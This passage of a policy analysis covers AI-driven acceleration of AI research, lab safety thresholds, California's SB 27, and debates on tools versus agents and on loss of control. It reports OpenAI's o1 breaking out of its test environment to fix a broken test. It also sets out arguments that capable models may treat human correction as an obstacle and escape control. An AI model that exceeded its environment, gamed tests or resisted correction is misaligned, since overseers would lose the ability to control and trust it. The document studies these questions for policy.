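METR's other November report covers public models from several developers. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, update METR's best-known measure, the time horizon. Skilled people first attempt a set of tasks, mostly in software, and the time they need serves as the measure of difficulty. A model then attempts the same tasks. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the testers fit a logistic curve to the results, the same kind of equation as in the fraud-scoring model:

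probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(a − b × log t)))

Here t is the time a person needs to complete the task, and a and b are numbers fitted to one model's results. The 50% time horizon is the value of t at which the model has a 50% chance of success. A model with a ten-hour horizon may finish a ten-hour task in minutes, because t measures the person's time.

On METR's original chart, the length of task that the best models could complete doubled every four months. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), the update adds tasks that are more open-ended or take people far longer, and shows that some capabilities are still improving exponentially. The trend seems robust, since ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take and found that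 the doubling time changed by less than 10%. The horizons were less reliable, because a systematic error in the human times could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Doublings of the time horizon do not represent equal progress either. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that difficulty for AI barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and those that take thirty. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

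In Newsroom America's account, the bottleneck is judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests useful. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good results, works best when a computer can check the answer, and a computer can't easily check whether a research direction is promising. But METR rated newer models, such as Anthropic's Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, whereas models a year earlier were clearly below it.

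Choosing what to test is part of the research cycle, so this weakness directly affects whether AI could run the cycle alone. It matters much less to whether AI speeds up researchers, who can make those choices themselves.

### How much of the speed-up is real

Sceptics question how well AI does research work and how much of the faster progress it has caused. OpenAI's internal figures show weaker performance than the time horizons would suggest. Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks on the software that runs trained models. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares such data with estimates extrapolated from METR's chart. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizon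 was 33 times as long as the one OpenAI measured on its own work and 41 times as long as Google's.

Some gap between test results and results in real work is expected, because real work is messier. An employee may describe a task badly or ask for something impossible, which lowers the success rate without showing that the model is weak. But the gap matters for forecasts because researchers do real work. Epoch AI, a research group, also found that the acceleration in its own measures was concentrated in programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check. It warned that the acceleration may not extend to other tasks.

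Reports of productivity gains need similar caution. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic reported that its typical engineer was adding eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstated the real gain. In a survey that METR (2026) published in May, respondents thought AI had tripled their speed but made their work only 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR's staff, who knew of earlier research in which people overestimated such gains, gave the lowest estimates of any group.

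A different objection accepts the acceleration but gives AI less of the credit. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, starts from a model in which

software progress ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If AI makes researchers K times more productive, they have K times as many ideas to test, and a sensible company gives them more computing for those tests. If it supplies K times as much, software progress rises by a factor of K^0.55 × K^0.45 = K. AI labour then accounts for 55% of the increase and computing for 45%. Multiplying METR's figure of 80% by 55% attributes about 44% of the acceleration to AI. METR's finding that training compute was not the cause does not rule this out, because a company can run more experiments without making its main training runs grow faster.

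Tadepalli's calculation assumes that Anthropic increased its research compute in step with its researchers' productivity, and the company has not published the figures needed to check this. It is also unclear how to divide the credit if the company bought the extra computing because AI had made it worth buying. The objection is still worth lawmakers' attention because it suggests that they could slow AI research by limiting computing, even if they could not control how well AI writes code.

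At the other extreme, Lifland and colleagues read METR's report as evidence that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Before the report, even their most aggressive forecast gave less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November 2026. They now all expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. Their forecast depends on the recent trend continuing in the parts of research where there is the least evidence. But even the lower estimates of the current speed-up are large enough to make it risky to wait for full automation before making any rules.

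### Thresholds set by the laboratories

The leading developers include self-improvement in their safety frameworks, which describe the capabilities that should trigger stronger precautions. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of July 2026, as Cotra summarises it, sets two conditions for its dramatic acceleration threshold. Overall progress must be, or be expected to become, twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to research. It must also be plausible that the cause is AI automating research rather than faster growth in computing or other inputs.

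Both conditions are hard to check from outside. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private version of that report and, according to Brinsa, calculated from one of its leading indicators that the factor was 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Anthropic later told investors that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra, who works at METR but had no part in the study, believes Anthropic has already met it. If Tadepalli is right about computing, the condition on causes is more doubtful.

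OpenAI and Google DeepMind have used other measures. In OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, a model reaches the "High" level if it helps researchers as much as a capable mid-career engineer assisting each of them would. It reaches the "Critical" level if it can fully automate AI research, or if, for several months, it allows a model generation's worth of progress in a fifth of the time that took in 2024. Google DeepMind's framework of September 2025 has one level for AI that substantially accelerates AI progress and another for AI that can replace any of Google's AI research teams at a similar cost.

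A threshold set only at full automation would come too late, because AI could speed up research substantially before fully automating it. In May, METR (2026) criticized an earlier Anthropic risk report for overlooking this possibility. A threshold based on the pace of progress avoids that problem, but it reveals the danger only after the pace has changed, unless it relies on the developer's forecast.

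Anthropic has also tried a restriction that doesn't require measuring the pace of progress. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that as an experiment the company would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research (research to make models more capable). A fixed delay has more effect when progress is faster. If a generation takes 120 days to develop, a 14-day wait adds at most 12% to the cycle, and less in practice because researchers can keep using the previous model. If a generation takes 30 days, the same wait could add almost half.

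### California's SB 27

State Senator Josh Becker introduced SB 27, the Keeping Human Control of AI Act, on 8 December 2026. The bill would require this kind of delay and set a limit on computing. In *Analyzing SB 27*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) describe the bill as introduced. They support it and have advised one of its sponsoring organisations.

The bill applies to "very large frontier developers", meaning those that have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research and development in the past twelve months and have trained at least one model with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. From 1 April 2027, such a developer could use only a certain percentage of its compute for frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. After last changing a frontier model's weights, it would also have to wait a set period before using the model to automate its own frontier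 research. During the wait it could still train and test the model, use it for safety and security, and sell access to customers. The bill leaves the percentage and the length of the wait blank.

Tadepalli's formula gives a rough idea of how the limit on computing could affect software progress. If a developer had to halve its research compute and nothing else changed, progress would fall to about 73% (0.5^0.45) of its previous rate. A cap above what developers already use would have no effect.

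Developers would have to report how they divide their compute, but independent checks would begin only in October 2028, eighteen months after the cap. Because each developer could choose how to count operations, it could pick the method that makes its research share look smallest. Lifland and colleagues also worry that a start-up could do the research with a large developer's newest model, without any wait, and that the results would reach the developer.

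### Where ordinary data tools stand

An ordinary data-analysis tool falls far outside these rules. Suppose the agency's fraud-scoring model has 20 inputs and 21 weights, and fitting it takes 100 passes through the two million claims. The formula for training compute, 6 × P × D, gives about 6 × 21 × 200 million, or 2.5 × 10¹⁰ FLOP. SB 27's threshold for a frontier model is about 400 trillion times higher. The agency also doesn't spend $1 billion a year on frontier research, and it can refit and tune its model as often as it likes.

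Anthropic's threshold excludes such tools for a different reason. By the simple formula, a tool can double the pace of research only if it takes over at least half of the work. A tool that eliminates data cleaning, where that is 10% of the work, speeds research up by a factor of only 1.1. Even inside a large AI company, a script that removes duplicate pages from training text would face no waiting period under SB 27, because it is not a frontier model. The chip time it used would probably count towards the cap, along with the chip time for everything else the company ran for frontier research.

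The agency's data agent is a closer case, since it may run on a frontier model and can train a fraud-scoring model by itself. Although this is literally AI building AI, it is not frontier research, and SB 27 lets developers serve customers from the first day. If the developer's own staff used the same model in its first week to clean the training data for its successor, the bill would probably forbid it. The rule therefore depends on both a property of the model and how the model is used. Reason reports that the Sanders-Casar bill to ban superintelligence would instead prohibit any system that can automate or greatly accelerate AI research.

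The compute threshold protects ordinary tools, but Lifland and colleagues think it also creates the bill's main weakness. Models trained with less than 10²⁵ FLOP face no waiting period, however good they are at research. Training methods are improving so fast that a new model just under the threshold may already be better than the older, larger models that developers could use during a wait of several months. A developer could then do its research with the smaller model and still comply with the law. Lifland and colleagues want legislators to remove or revise the exemption. If they remove it, the bill will need another way to distinguish a small research model from a fraud-scoring tool. The obvious test is whether the developer uses the model for frontier research.

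## The case for separate rules and the objections to it

California's SB 27 would restrict how the largest developers use their newest models, but it would not restrict the welfare agency's fraud-scoring model. Two arguments support treating them differently. The safety argument is that only broad, autonomous systems could escape human control. The institutional argument is that the tests, audits and liability rules that suit a tool with one task work badly for a model with thousands of uses. Someone who finds loss of control far-fetched can still accept the institutional argument.

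### The safety argument

The safety argument has three premises:

- Loss of control requires broad capability and autonomy.
- Narrow data tools lack both.
- Legal duties should follow danger.

Its conclusion is that the strictest duties belong to general systems.

The premise about loss of control rests on what a system would need to keep running against people's wishes. It would have to recognise that someone might stop it, find a way to prevent that and carry out the plan, which takes knowledge of computers and people as well as the means to act. The fraud-scoring model only turns a row of inputs into a number between 0 and 1, and it has no information about the officials who might switch it off. Making its scores more accurate would not give it that information or the means to act.

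Narrow software can escape human control in a looser sense. Automated trading programs can lose a firm's money faster than its staff can react, and Australia's Robodebt scheme claimed false debts for years. In both cases, the difficulty is noticing the fault or deciding to act on it, since the software does not prevent anyone from switching it off.

The premise about narrow tools is too strong. The deduplication script runs at night with nobody present, so it has autonomy but no breadth. The argument still holds if loss of control requires both properties, because a tool that lacks either one can't cause it.

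A more serious gap is that the premises show only that narrow tools cannot cause loss of control. The argument also needs the premise that some general systems pose a real risk of it, which is the point people disagree about most. Finally, it assumes that no narrow system poses a comparable danger of another kind, and specialised biological models give reason to doubt this.

### The institutional argument

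Wang and colleagues give the fullest version of the institutional argument. They ask which regulatory methods of the past decade still work for general-purpose models and find four differences that matter.

The most basic difference is what the systems are for. Narrow tools for hiring, lending and benefits all help make decisions about people, so the same general principles can cover them. A general-purpose model can also write children's stories, legal documents and code, which may contain unsuitable material, invented facts and security holes respectively. These uses have little in common except the model's technical properties, such as its size and training compute. Rules on the model itself therefore tend to be "broad in scope, but shallow in substance".

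General-purpose models are also harder to test. A test of a task-specific tool has an obvious target, can cover the inputs the tool will receive in practice, and gives the same result when repeated. The welfare agency can hold back 2,500 old claims and count how often its fraud-scoring model is right. If the model is right 90% of the time, the standard error is √(0.9 × 0.1 / 2,500), or 0.6 percentage points, so its accuracy on similar claims is probably within about 1.2 points of 90%.

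Testing the data agent on the same 2,500 claims would not show how well it translates appeal letters. Developers therefore test broad abilities such as reasoning, typically with multiple-choice or yes-or-no questions. Wang and colleagues consider the link between scores on these tests and performance on real tasks "often quite tenuous", partly because the same model behaves differently after fine-tuning or with another prompt. They therefore criticise SB 1047, a vetoed California bill that would have required developers to assess, before release, whether a model could cause or enable critical harm.

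This criticism goes too far for some harms. A model's fairness to claimants depends heavily on where and how an agency uses it, but its ability to find security holes in common software depends much less on the setting. Testing a model under the most favourable conditions gives a rough upper limit on what users could do with it, although better tools built around it may later raise that limit.

The third difference is that general-purpose models raise questions in more areas of law. Task-specific tools mostly raised questions of discrimination and due process. General-purpose models have added questions of copyright, because they can reproduce protected works, and defamation, because they invent plausible falsehoods about real people. They can also be used to commit fraud with cloned voices, and may help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. Each field has its own doctrines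 and experts, and Wang and colleagues doubt that a single AI statute could serve them all.

Finally, responsibility is harder to assign for a general-purpose model. The developer of a fraud-scoring model usually knows how the customer will use it and can foresee the likely harms, and the law mostly holds people liable only for harms they could foresee. Telephone makers, for example, are not liable for crimes that people plan by phone. If the data agent wrongly deletes a thousand claims, the fault might lie with the company that trained the model, the company that connected it to the agency's files, or the official who wrote the instructions. Under product liability law, the supplier of a component is generally liable only if the component itself was defective or the supplier was substantially involved in building it into the product. But applying this rule requires a court to distinguish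 the component from the product, which is harder when a second company has changed the model by fine-tuning it.

Wang and colleagues don't conclude that the original developers should escape responsibility. There are only a few of them, and they keep control of the models everyone else depends on. The institutional argument therefore supports different methods of regulation, but it doesn't by itself show that general-purpose models need stricter ones.

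### Why the default should still be rules on uses

Wang and colleagues recommend that regulators mostly target uses and consequences for both general-purpose models and narrow tools, even though the two differ so much. Relying on technical proxies instead can misjudge the danger. For example, a compute threshold can leave out a program that uses little compute but spreads misinformation, and can catch a harmless climate model.

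Technical rules also encourage evasion. EU law on genetically modified crops targeted recombinant DNA technology, which lets scientists insert chosen genes. Seed producers turned to mutagenesis, in which breeders use chemicals or radiation to cause random genetic changes and keep the useful ones. The resulting crops had commercially similar traits, and Wang and colleagues note that they may carry equal or greater risks. An AI developer could similarly avoid regulation by staying just under a compute threshold, as SB 27 would allow.

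They would still allow technical proxies as a last resort, under three conditions:

- Rules that ignore the technology are demonstrably impractical for the risk in question.
- The risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology.
- The benefits of the rule outweigh its harms.

Nuclear safety illustrates the need for technical rules when a disaster would be irreversible, since punishing a power company after a meltdown would be too late. Software that makes sexual images of real people without consent illustrates the condition about attributable harm. The harm is immediate, easy to cause and well documented, so a law might require image generators to have filters that block such images. Facial recognition is an example of weighing harms against benefits. Several American cities and states have banned it for some government uses because they judged the threat to privacy greater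 than the gain in security.

Loss of control meets the condition about impracticality fairly easily. A use-based rule would come too late if a model did harm while its developer was still testing it, as agents did in 2026. The plausibility requirement is harder to apply. Wang and colleagues want the harm to be "evidence-based", but also observe that catastrophic harms have little or no historical data. If only past disasters counted as evidence, no government could act before the first one. Their condition makes more sense if test results also count, and they do treat catastrophic risk as a distinctive feature of general-purpose AI and a reason to regulate the technology.

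Their last recommendation is to look beyond AI to what they call the risk chain, the steps between an intention and a harm. Someone who wanted to make a biological weapon would need knowledge, materials, equipment and laboratory skill. AI may make the knowledge easier to get, but not the materials. Regulators should find out which steps their existing rules depend on, check whether AI weakens them, and strengthen those that still work as barriers. This works best when causing the harm requires physical steps. An AI agent that acts entirely through computers would face fewer of these barriers.

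### Biological models

Some biological models may be dangerous even though they are narrow. They learn from DNA or protein sequences and help scientists understand or design them, mostly for medicine. Such a model can't plan, bargain or write software, so it poses no risk of loss of control, but someone could misuse it to help create something harmful, and the results could be catastrophic.

The US government once set a stricter reporting threshold for biological models than for general ones. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, as printed in the Federal Register (2023), required companies to report on any model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained primarily on biological sequence data, the threshold was 10²³, a thousand times lower. The reports had to cover training plans, the security of the model's weights and the results of tests for dangerous abilities. CSET's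 *Breaking Down the Biden AI EO* observed that biological models would therefore get more oversight than general-purpose ones.

Training ESM3, the protein model that probably falls outside the EU's general-purpose category, took about ten times as much computation as the order's biological threshold and about a hundredth of its general one. The order used the biological threshold, 10²³ operations, to pick out a kind of narrow model. By coincidence, the European Commission uses the same figure as a sign that a model may be general-purpose.

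President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, as the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025) records. This ended the thresholds, and no federal reporting duty has replaced them. The order on AI and cybersecurity that Trump signed in June does not compel companies to share information about their latest models either, according to Axios' *Trump dodges AI rules for now with latest executive order* (2026).

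Existing federal rules mostly concern laboratories and DNA suppliers. The Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues* (2026) explains that a July policy on high-risk biological research applies when researchers plan to make or alter a dangerous organism after designing it on a computer. The policy doesn't prohibit purely computational work, including model development, unless it involves an entity of concern, such as one in a country the government considers a threat. A 5 November policy on orders for synthetic DNA and RNA puts duties on suppliers and their customers, but not necessarily on developers of biological models.

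Under the November policy described in the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* (2026), anyone with federal funding for life sciences must buy DNA only from certified suppliers, which must verify their customers, screen orders and keep records for at least eight years. Machines that make DNA inside a laboratory must block jobs that a verified screening system has not authorised, apart from limited offline use. Institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. But the policy takes full effect only in October 2027, and it does not cover companies, private laboratories or individuals without federal money. Bills in both houses of Congress could close that gap.

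The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security's *Biosecurity Guide to the AI Action Plan* notes that the idea of linking screening to research funding came from the revoked order. A later Trump order renewed that link, but no later order renewed the threshold for models. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) examines screening efforts in the UK, the EU and New Zealand, and suggests that American requirements could spread abroad because foreign suppliers want access to the US market.

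Screening fits the risk-chain approach well, because a design harms nobody until someone makes it. The Congressional Research Service adds that AI-generated designs may not work. However, it also reports a warning from the National Institute of Standards and Technology that current screening tools might miss some AI-designed sequences, which is a reason to have some checks on the models as well. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade and colleagues, 2026) treats general-purpose models and biological tools as separate governance problems. This seems right, since a chatbot might mainly help novices and a specialised model might mainly help experts.

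Biological models are a good objection to the safety argument's conclusion, but not to its premises. If legal duties should depend on how dangerous a model is, a narrow model that could be misused catastrophically needs strict duties, even though it can't escape human control. Legislators who exempt "data-analysis tools" should take care with protein models, which make predictions from a dataset and so would be exempt unless the law made an exception for them.

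### Do tools become agents?

Another objection is that an AI built as a tool may not remain one. The debate goes back to 2012, when Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, a critique of a research group that was trying to prevent disasters from advanced AI. Karnofsky thought the group had neglected the difference between a tool and an agent. His main example, in a passage reprinted in *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, is Google Maps. The program plans routes far better than he could, but it has no goal that it tries to achieve in the world. It shows a route, and the driver decides whether to take it. Karnofsky suggested that a much more intelligent AI might work in the same way.

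Karnofsky had also sketched such a tool as a few lines of pseudocode. The program goes through the possible actions a, predicts the outcome of each one, gives that outcome a score U for how well it serves the user's request, and keeps the best:

a* = the action with the highest U(predicted outcome of a)

A tool then reports the action a*, while an agent carries it out. The steps before that are the same, so a programmer could turn one into the other with very little work. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who had discussed the idea with Karnofsky, raised this problem early on.

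People often do make that change. A system administrator who commented on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* said that administrators usually start automating by writing a program that answers a question. Once the answers prove reliable, they let the program act on them with as little human input as possible. The commenter called the path from question-answerer to tool to agent "a natural progression", but said it had taken many errors to learn how to do this safely. Another commenter doubted that human approval would protect much even without such a change. A driver can judge a route, but someone who follows a long and complicated plan without understanding it has given up most of the control that approval was supposed to preserve.

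*Tools want to become agents* considers a very capable AI tool that is asked for the best plan to achieve a goal with the available resources. The tool is one of those resources, and perhaps the most powerful, so the best plan may be to let it act by itself. If so, a tool that answers truthfully would recommend that plan. The argument applies only to a system that can make plans about the whole world, including itself, which a fraud-scoring model cannot do.

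In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the essayist Gwern argues that an agent that acts without waiting for approval is faster and more useful, so companies that insist on tools will lose business to competitors that offer agents. Gwern also expects agents to be more intelligent, because a system that chooses its own actions can also choose which data to learn from and when to think for longer. A possible reply is that prediction and action are different specialisms. Language models, for instance, got much of their ability by predicting fixed text, before anyone trained them to act.

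Eric Drexler, an engineer then at Oxford, offered an alternative in a 2019 report, *Reframing Superintelligence*. He imagined advanced AI as a large collection of services, each for a bounded task, with some developing further services. Together these could do everything that people want from a general intelligence, without one agent pursuing goals of its own. Drexler did not deny that people would also build agents. *Unfortunately, I think that tool AIs want to become agents* quotes a later post in which he says of concerns about agents that "their importance is assumed, not debated". The essay concedes that tools may well be useful parts of a safe general system, but argues that anyone who can build such a system could probably use the same methods to build a dangerous agent.

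Yoshua Bengio and co-authors made a more specific proposal in 2025, which they called Scientist AI. It would consist of a model that generates theories to explain the available data and a component that answers questions by weighing those theories. It would have no goals in the world and take no actions. One use would be to check what other AI systems want to do:

P(harm) = Σ P(theory) × P(harm if the theory is true)

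Suppose the data agent is about to delete 5,000 claims. There is a 90% probability that they are duplicates, in which case deleting them has a 1% chance of causing harm. There is a 10% probability that many belong to different people, in which case the chance of harm is 80%. The overall chance of harm is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.8, or about 9%. If the agency allows no more than 5%, the check blocks the deletion, but a system that considered only the most likely theory would have allowed it. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why the proposal depends on considering several theories. Tallinn's objection still applies, because someone could ask the system which action would best achieve a goal and then write a program to carry out the answer.

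The market has mostly developed as Gwern predicted. Developers first sold chatbots that answered questions and now sell agents that operate other software. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website of the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, says that developers want agents because their customers do. It also argues that engineers can't simply choose to build docile tools, because training a model to solve harder problems tends to make it more driven. Its examples include OpenAI's o1, which broke out of its test environment to fix a broken test.

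None of this makes a narrow data tool dangerous in the sense meant in the safety argument. If the agency connected its fraud-scoring model to the payments system and let it suspend benefits automatically, the model would have more autonomy and could do more harm, but it would not gain a wider range of abilities. Karnofsky and his critics were arguing about systems that could already plan almost anything. Their debate applies directly to general-purpose models restricted to analysis, because a customer can turn one into an agent by adding software.

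### AI as normal technology

Other critics doubt that even very capable agents would take control away from people. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out this view in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. By "normal" they mean that AI is a tool people can and should keep control of, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. The word does not imply that AI is unimportant, since they put electricity and the internet in the same class. They consider superintelligence, as usually described, incoherent.

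Narayanan and Kapoor separate three stages in their main argument. Researchers invent methods, companies build products from them, and people and organisations decide whether to adopt the products. Each stage has its own limits on speed, so a sudden advance in the laboratory need not cause a sudden change in society. They expect the large economic effects to take decades and predict that more and more human work will consist of controlling AI. They also argue that drastic interventions, based on the belief that people can't control superintelligent AI, would do real damage if AI turned out to be normal. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they added that normal technology need not be mundane or predictable.

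In November 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan restated the position with Rishi Bommasani in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, 2026). They chart opinions by how seriously people take AI's power to transform society and how seriously people take the obstacles outside the laboratory. They accuse many AI executives, and some of the industry's fiercest critics, of taking only the power seriously. They say people who defend existing institutions against all change make the opposite mistake. In medicine, for example, AI may find new drugs quickly while clinical trials still take years. Kapoor and colleagues would treat that delay as something to study and shorten, not as proof that AI won't matter.

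The 2025 essay rejected fast takeoff, so readers might be surprised by how much more weight the restatement gives to recursive self-improvement. Kapoor and colleagues expect capabilities to keep improving quickly and want early warning if AI begins to automate AI research. But they see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with checkable answers and on open-ended tasks. In their first test of open-ended research, expert reviewers rejected the papers written by AI agents. They plan to repeat the test as models improve.

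People on the other side of the debate expect AI to escape control soon. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or ‘Super Intelligent’?*, mentions Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September with a warning that AI could "kill us all by the end of the decade". They usually reason that when developers train models to succeed at hard tasks, the models also become better at getting round obstacles, and that nobody can reliably check what goals a model has acquired. A sufficiently capable model might treat human correction as another obstacle. Drastic limits then look like a small sacrifice, because a society that has lost control of AI may not get a chance to repair the mistake.

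Kapoor and colleagues are persuasive about the effects of AI on hospitals, courts and welfare offices, which change slowly however capable models become. Their argument is weaker for the companies that build the models. Those companies can use a new model in their own research as soon as it works, without clinical trials or much delay in adoption, and measurements at Anthropic suggest that AI is already speeding up progress there. If people lose control of an AI system, it could plausibly happen at one of these companies first. But a model that improves quickly on checkable tasks does not necessarily gain the judgement to outwit everyone who oversees it.

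The two camps disagree more about the future than about present policy. In *Common ground between AI 2027 & AI as normal technology* (2025), Kapoor and coauthors from both sides agree that alignment, the problem of making AI reliably do what people intend, remains unsolved. They support transparency from developers, independent audits, keeping AI from controlling critical systems by itself, and preventing unmonitored recursive self-improvement.

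Some invented numbers show how this agreement is possible. Let a loss of control cost society 10,000 units of harm, and let its probability be p. A duty to test and report costs 1 unit and removes a twentieth of the risk, so it is worthwhile when

p × 0.05 × 10,000 > 1, or p > 0.2%

A ban costs 500 units and removes half of the risk, so it is worthwhile when

p × 0.5 × 10,000 > 500, or p > 10%

Someone who puts the probability at 1% should support the testing duty and oppose the ban, while someone who puts it at 30% should support both. Nobody knows how much either measure would cost or how much of the risk it would remove. But modest duties on the most capable models can be reasonable without agreement on the probability, while a ban requires much more confidence that the danger is real.

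### Competition for attention

Even if the danger is real, focusing on it may draw attention away from harms that have already happened. Sinha argues that talk of superintelligent beings misdirects public concern and derails legal and policy debates, and counts roughly one such wave of alarm a year since 2023. In a speech at the United Nations in September 2026, President Trump proposed calling frontier AI "super intelligence" and said that whoever wins it "wins". He used the term to promote a race, so interest in superintelligence doesn't always lead to caution.

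In *Artificial Intelligence*, the linguist Emily Bender (2026) objects to the broader term as well, arguing that "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. It covers systems that predict protein shapes, play chess, transcribe speech and produce text, and she regards grouping them together as part of the sales pitch. A brief from Harvard's Ash Center recommends that researchers and funders turn away from centralised, autonomous general intelligence towards technology that helps people cooperate, such as Wikipedia.

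The opposite complaint is that people who care about present harms have ignored advanced AI. Transformer's *The left is missing out on AI* argues that the political left has largely refused to engage with it and has left the subject to the right. It quotes Joshua Achiam of OpenAI, who expects the left to regard this as "a generational mistake".

Evidence that one kind of rule has displaced the other is hard to find. The EU postponed its duties for tools like the fraud-scoring model but not those for general-purpose models, which looks like displacement, though the legislators gave other reasons. In the United States, Colorado passed a law on automated decisions about people in the same year that Trump signed an order with no reporting duty for new frontier models. Displacement is still possible because legislators' time is limited. The remedy is to write the two sets of rules separately and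 fund both, because a regulator that audits benefit decisions needs different staff from one that tests frontier models. Bender's complaint also supports separation, since a term that covers both protein models and chatbots is a poor basis for a single set of duties.

### Which premises survive

The premise that loss of control requires both broad capability and autonomy still holds. The strongest arguments that tools become agents concern systems with general abilities, and they include no account of how a fraud-scoring tool could resist an official.

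Narrow data tools lack breadth, which is enough for the safety argument. They don't all lack autonomy, since many run without supervision and their owners can easily give them more power to act. An exemption should therefore depend on what a system can do. A general-purpose model does not become narrow because a customer promises to use it only for analysis.

The principle that more dangerous AI should face stricter duties also holds, but it doesn't neatly separate narrow AI from general AI. It supports strict duties for some narrow biological models because they can be misused, and for tools that decide benefit claims because of the harm they do to claimants. It doesn't justify strict duties for a small chatbot merely because the chatbot is general.

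The unstated premise, that some general systems pose a real risk of loss of control, is plausible but unproven. Its plausibility is enough to justify testing, reporting and independent audits for the most capable models, and even people who regard AI as normal technology accept much of this. A ban would need stronger evidence or a greater willingness to act without it.

The premises of the institutional argument hold, except that tests for some dangerous abilities can work before anyone knows how customers will use a model. For most other harms, an official who uses the data agent to score claims should have the same duties as one who uses the fraud-scoring model, and the company that trained the agent's model should have to give the agency the information it needs to meet those duties.

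## Thresholds that pick out frontier models

A law that requires testing of the most capable models, or outside audits of their developers, needs a rule for identifying those models. Legislators in Europe, the United States and South Korea have relied mainly on training compute. Developers can estimate it before training begins, and ordinary data-analysis tools use far less than the thresholds legislators have chosen. But compute is only a proxy for danger, and as training methods improve, developers can build more capable models without exceeding the threshold.

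### The arithmetic that spares data tools

The formula for training compute, 6 × P × D, shows how large the gap is. Suppose a developer trains a language model with 400 billion parameters (P) on 15 trillion tokens (D):

6 × (4 × 10¹¹) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP

Now suppose an insurer fits a regression with 100 features to 10 million past claims and goes through the data 100 times. Each feature has one weight, and each row counts as one training example on each pass:

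6 × 100 × (10⁷ × 100) = 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP

A laptop can fit the insurer's regression in seconds. Training the language model takes 60 trillion times as much computation, because it has 4 billion times as many weights and is trained on 15,000 times as many examples. The insurer would have to refit its regression every second for 500,000 years to use a total of 10²⁵ FLOP, the EU's threshold for models with systemic risk.

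Much larger data tools are also well below the thresholds. A retailer might predict demand with a neural network of 10 million weights, trained with ten passes through a billion sales records. Training it takes about 6 × 10¹⁷ FLOP, less than a ten-millionth of the EU's threshold. A compute threshold therefore excludes such tools without a list of exempt software like Colorado's, and without anyone having to decide whether a regression is AI.

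Many recent language models use only some of their parameters for each token. For these models, P counts only the parameters in use.

### Five enacted laws

The table compares five laws as of December 2026.

| Law | Compute | Revenue test | Main duties | Dates and status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | More than 10²⁵ FLOP creates a presumption of systemic risk | None | Evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents, keep the model secure | Has applied to new models since August 2025; fines possible since August 2026 |
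| California SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the fuller duties | Publish a safety framework and a report on each new model; report critical incidents within 15 days | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ | Same as California | Similar to California, but with 72 hours to report incidents | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ | Same as California | Similar to New York, plus a yearly independent audit | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027, with frameworks and audits from 2028 |
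| South Korea AI Basic Act | At least 10²⁶, plus two other criteria | None | Manage risks throughout the model's life; report safety incidents within 24 hours | In force since 22 January 2026; grace period of at least a year for fines |

The language model in the example, trained with 3.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, would be presumed to have systemic risk in Europe but would fall below the threshold everywhere else. Its developer would need to train it on almost three times as much text to reach 10²⁶ FLOP with the same number of parameters.

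The EU presumes that such a model has "high impact capabilities", according to the official text in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 51*. *General-Purpose AI Model Governance* lists the duties that follow, including adversarial testing, which means deliberately trying to make the model misbehave. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission Publishes Guidelines on Obligations for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) explains that a provider can contest the presumption with evidence about what the model can do.

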